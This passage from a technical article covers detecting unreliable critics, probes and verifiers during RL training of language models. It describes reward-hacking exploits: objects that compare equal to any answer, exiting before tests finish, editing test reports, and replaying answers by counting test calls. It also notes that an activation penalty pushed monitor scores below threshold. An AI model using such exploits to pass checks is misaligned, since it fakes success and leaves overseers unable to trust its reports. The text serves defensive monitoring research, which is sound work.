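because the two rollouts' chance deviations are independent and average zero. If the critic predicts 0.6 and the true rate is 0.3, the product averages 0.09, the squared error. Individual products are noisy and can be negative, so the estimate needs many prompts, but a perfect critic scores zero on average.

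### Repeated checks and false alarms

A test with a 5% false-alarm rate will eventually flag a perfect critic if developers keep repeating it. Over 20 independent checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. Checking three domains separately on 18 occasions means 54 checks, which raises the chance to 94%.

One solution is to divide the 5% among the planned checks. With 20 checks, each gets 0.25%, and a margin of 0.05 requires 914 rollouts per check instead of 385. The number of checks has to be chosen in advance, and the more checks there are, the more rollouts each one needs.

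A sequential test allows a check after every rollout. To look for overestimates, start with an evidence score M = 1 and update it after each fresh rollout:

M ← M × (1 + V̂ − R)

M starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1 + V̂ − R after each rollout, where V̂ is the critic's predicted pass rate and R is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. If the critic doesn't overestimate the pass rate on average, the expected multiplier is at most 1, and the probability that M ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, regardless of the number of checks. If the critic predicts 0.6 but the pass rate has fallen to 0.3, each failure multiplies M by 1.6 and each pass by 0.6, so M typically reaches 20 after about 17 rollouts. Smaller errors take longer to detect and need a multiplier closer to 1, such as 1 + k(V̂ − R) with a small k. Detecting a fall from 0.6 to 0.55 takes nearly 600 rollouts even with the best choice of k.

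This test is slow to detect a critic that starts well and drifts later, because M tends to shrink while the critic is accurate. After 100 rollouts at a true rate of 0.6, M would typically be below 0.00001. Resetting M to 1 whenever it falls below 1 solves this but makes false alarms inevitable in a long enough run. With an alarm threshold of 10,000, false alarms are at least 10,000 rollouts apart on average, and the test would still detect the fall to 0.3 after about 50 rollouts.

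Researchers have applied similar tests to individual attempts by AI agents. *E-valuator* (2025) treats a verifier's successive scores as evidence about whether an attempt will succeed, and limits the rate of false alarms. It does not test whether the critic has drifted since its last refit. Sequential tests for drift in RLVR critics seem to be rare, although the mathematics would be easy to adapt.

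No critic is perfectly calibrated, so a test of exact accuracy will eventually reject every critic. Developers should choose a tolerance, such as 0.05, and test whether the critic's error exceeds it by replacing V̂ in the update with V̂ − 0.05.

### Finding the cause

When an audit finds an error, fitting a new probe helps to identify the cause. If the old probe does badly on new labelled examples and the new one does well, the activations still contain the information and refitting should work. If both do badly, the information may be gone, or a more complex probe may be necessary. If both do well, the old probe's ranking is sound, but the overall level of its scores or the alarm threshold may still be wrong.

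The comparison should use the measure that matters for the critic's job. Duan's probes for high-stakes situations lost a median of only 0.014 in AUC after the model updates, but at a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary prompts, the share of high-stakes prompts they caught fell by a median of 12 percentage points. Duan also found that information available before an update can help predict which probes will deteriorate, so developers with a limited budget could check those first.

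Wong and colleagues' measure of representation drift shows whether the activations have moved, but not why. To find the cause, developers need a comparison run in which the probe scores every response but has no effect on the reward. If the probe's scores fall only when they affect the reward, training pressure is the likely cause.

A similar comparison helps with critics that replace the reward. A critic tends to overrate the responses it scores highest even when the policy isn't exploiting it, so the evidence of exploitation is an overestimate that grows faster than in a run where the critic does not affect the policy.

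### Checking the verifier

For programming tasks, the simplest independent check on the verifier is a second test suite that the policy cannot read or change and that is not used to compute the reward. In Beigi and colleagues' training run, such a suite would have given a warning soon after step 100. Wong and colleagues achieved the same purpose by closing the loophole for the evaluation, and Wen and colleagues did so by giving the judge a solution and marking scheme.

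Human reviewers can find problems that no one wrote a test for. Undetected hacks pass the verifier, so reviewers should mostly check a random sample of passing responses. If they find no hacks among 300, the true share is below 1% with 95% confidence. Showing that it is below 0.1% with the same confidence takes about 3,000 reviews. If 5% of passing responses are hacks and the policy passes 60% of the time, the pass rate overstates real success by 3 percentage points. Reviewing some failures as well would show how many correct responses the verifier rejects.

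Even an accurate verifier can reward a guess. *Double-Rollout Reinforcement Learning with Sampling-based Reward Estimation* (2026) tests for this on mathematics problems by keeping the first 90% of the reasoning in each response, generating new continuations and measuring how many are correct. If a response is correct but most of its continuations are wrong, the original answer was probably lucky. The test found this problem particularly among short correct responses. It would not expose a hack, though, because if the retained reasoning already leads to one, the continuations will usually complete it and pass again.

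### A monitor prepared before hacking begins

Hidden tests and human review find hacking only after it has started. *Proactive Monitoring and Mitigation of Reward Hacking in Recursively Improving AI* (Ustaomeroglu and Qu, November 2026) aims to have a monitor ready beforehand. It uses a coding environment with three loopholes: returning an object that compares as equal to any answer, ending the program before the tests finish, and altering the test report. The prompt described the loopholes and told the model not to use them.

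Representational Effective Theory (RET) uses a small network to give each token a hacking score based on a language model's hidden states. The network condenses the sequence of hidden states into 128 numbers and predicts how those numbers will change at the next token. It was trained on hidden states from GPT-OSS-20B, which almost never hacked, as that model processed 1,035 examples of reasoning and code written by another language model. About half of the examples used an exploit, and the rest either considered and rejected one or never mentioned one.

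They then froze the monitor and applied it to a version of the model that had learned to hack during reinforcement learning. The monitor raised an alarm when at least 20 tokens scored above 0.7. Among 553 responses, it caught all 278 hacks and raised 14 false alarms on the other 275. In ten of those 14, a language-model judge found reasoning related to an exploit. The AUC for individual tokens was 0.995. A linear probe trained on the same examples performed worse.

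This is strong evidence that a monitor trained on written examples can still work on a different model and on real behaviour, where Wong and colleagues' first coding probe did badly. But the conditions were favourable. The training examples showed the same three exploits that the model later used, and the prompt named them, so the model often discussed them openly. Simple text rules that search for those exploits labelled the responses, so a text search could already find every hack in the test. The monitor's detection rate on hacks that such rules miss is unknown.

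The test was also not entirely blind. The researchers had read some of the updated model's responses before designing the examples, and its outputs influenced their choice of alarm threshold. They tested only one update.

In a related experiment, Ustaomeroglu and Qu used the monitor to steer the model's hidden states away from hacking as it wrote. At several steering strengths, the three known exploits disappeared, but one steered response used an unanticipated hack. Its code counted how many times the tests had called it and returned prepared answers in order, so it passed the recorded tests without solving the problem.

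Ustaomeroglu and Qu's replay test is the most useful part of their work for detecting an unreliable critic. They trained new models with either the frozen monitor's score in the reward or a penalty applied directly to the activations. After 720 steps, they ran the original 553 responses through each model. With the score in the reward, the monitor still flagged nearly all the stored hacks. With the direct penalty, it flagged nothing in any of the three runs, and neither did three other types of monitor. However, the RET monitor with its usual scoring method still separated hacking tokens from others with an AUC of at least 0.992. Its scores had fallen below the threshold but their ranking was intact, so a new threshold might have restored detection.

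Replay needs no new labels and little computation, so developers could run it at every checkpoint, but it tests only whether the monitor still recognises old hacks. In these results, including a linear probe's score in the reward suppressed hacking about as well as RET did, so there is little reason to prefer RET to this simpler probe during training.

### Choosing a response

Explained variance takes little enough compute to calculate at every step, and random audits could run every few dozen steps. Replays and fresh probes are suited to checkpoints. Human review is the most expensive check, but it should happen even when no other measure shows a problem, because all the others can look normal while the verifier is accepting wrong answers.

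The right response depends on the cause. Falling back to group averages fixes a noisy baseline but requires several rollouts per prompt. It doesn't help when the verifier has been fooled, because the averages include the same false passes. If the critic replaces the final reward, the equivalent fallback is to finish every rollout and use its real score.

| Failure | Measure | Ground truth needed | Blind spot | Response |
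|---|---|---|---|---|
| The critic adds noise as a baseline | EV, and the version with mean squared error | Verifier scores from training | EV misses constant errors; both miss a fooled verifier | Fall back to group means |
| The pass rate has moved | Signed error in random audits, by domain | Fresh verifier scores | Errors that cancel within a domain; a fooled verifier | Refit, and use group means until the error falls |
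| The activations have moved | Old probe against a fresh one; replay of stored text | Stored text with labels that still hold | New kinds of response | Refit or reset the threshold |
| The policy exploits the critic | Growing overestimates, compared with a run where the critic has no effect | Fresh outcomes from a source other than the critic | Exploits too rare to appear in the audit | Stop using the critic in the reward |
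| The policy fools the verifier | Hidden tests; human review of passing responses | Intended success | Rare hacks; mistakes by the tests or reviewers | Stop training and repair the verifier |
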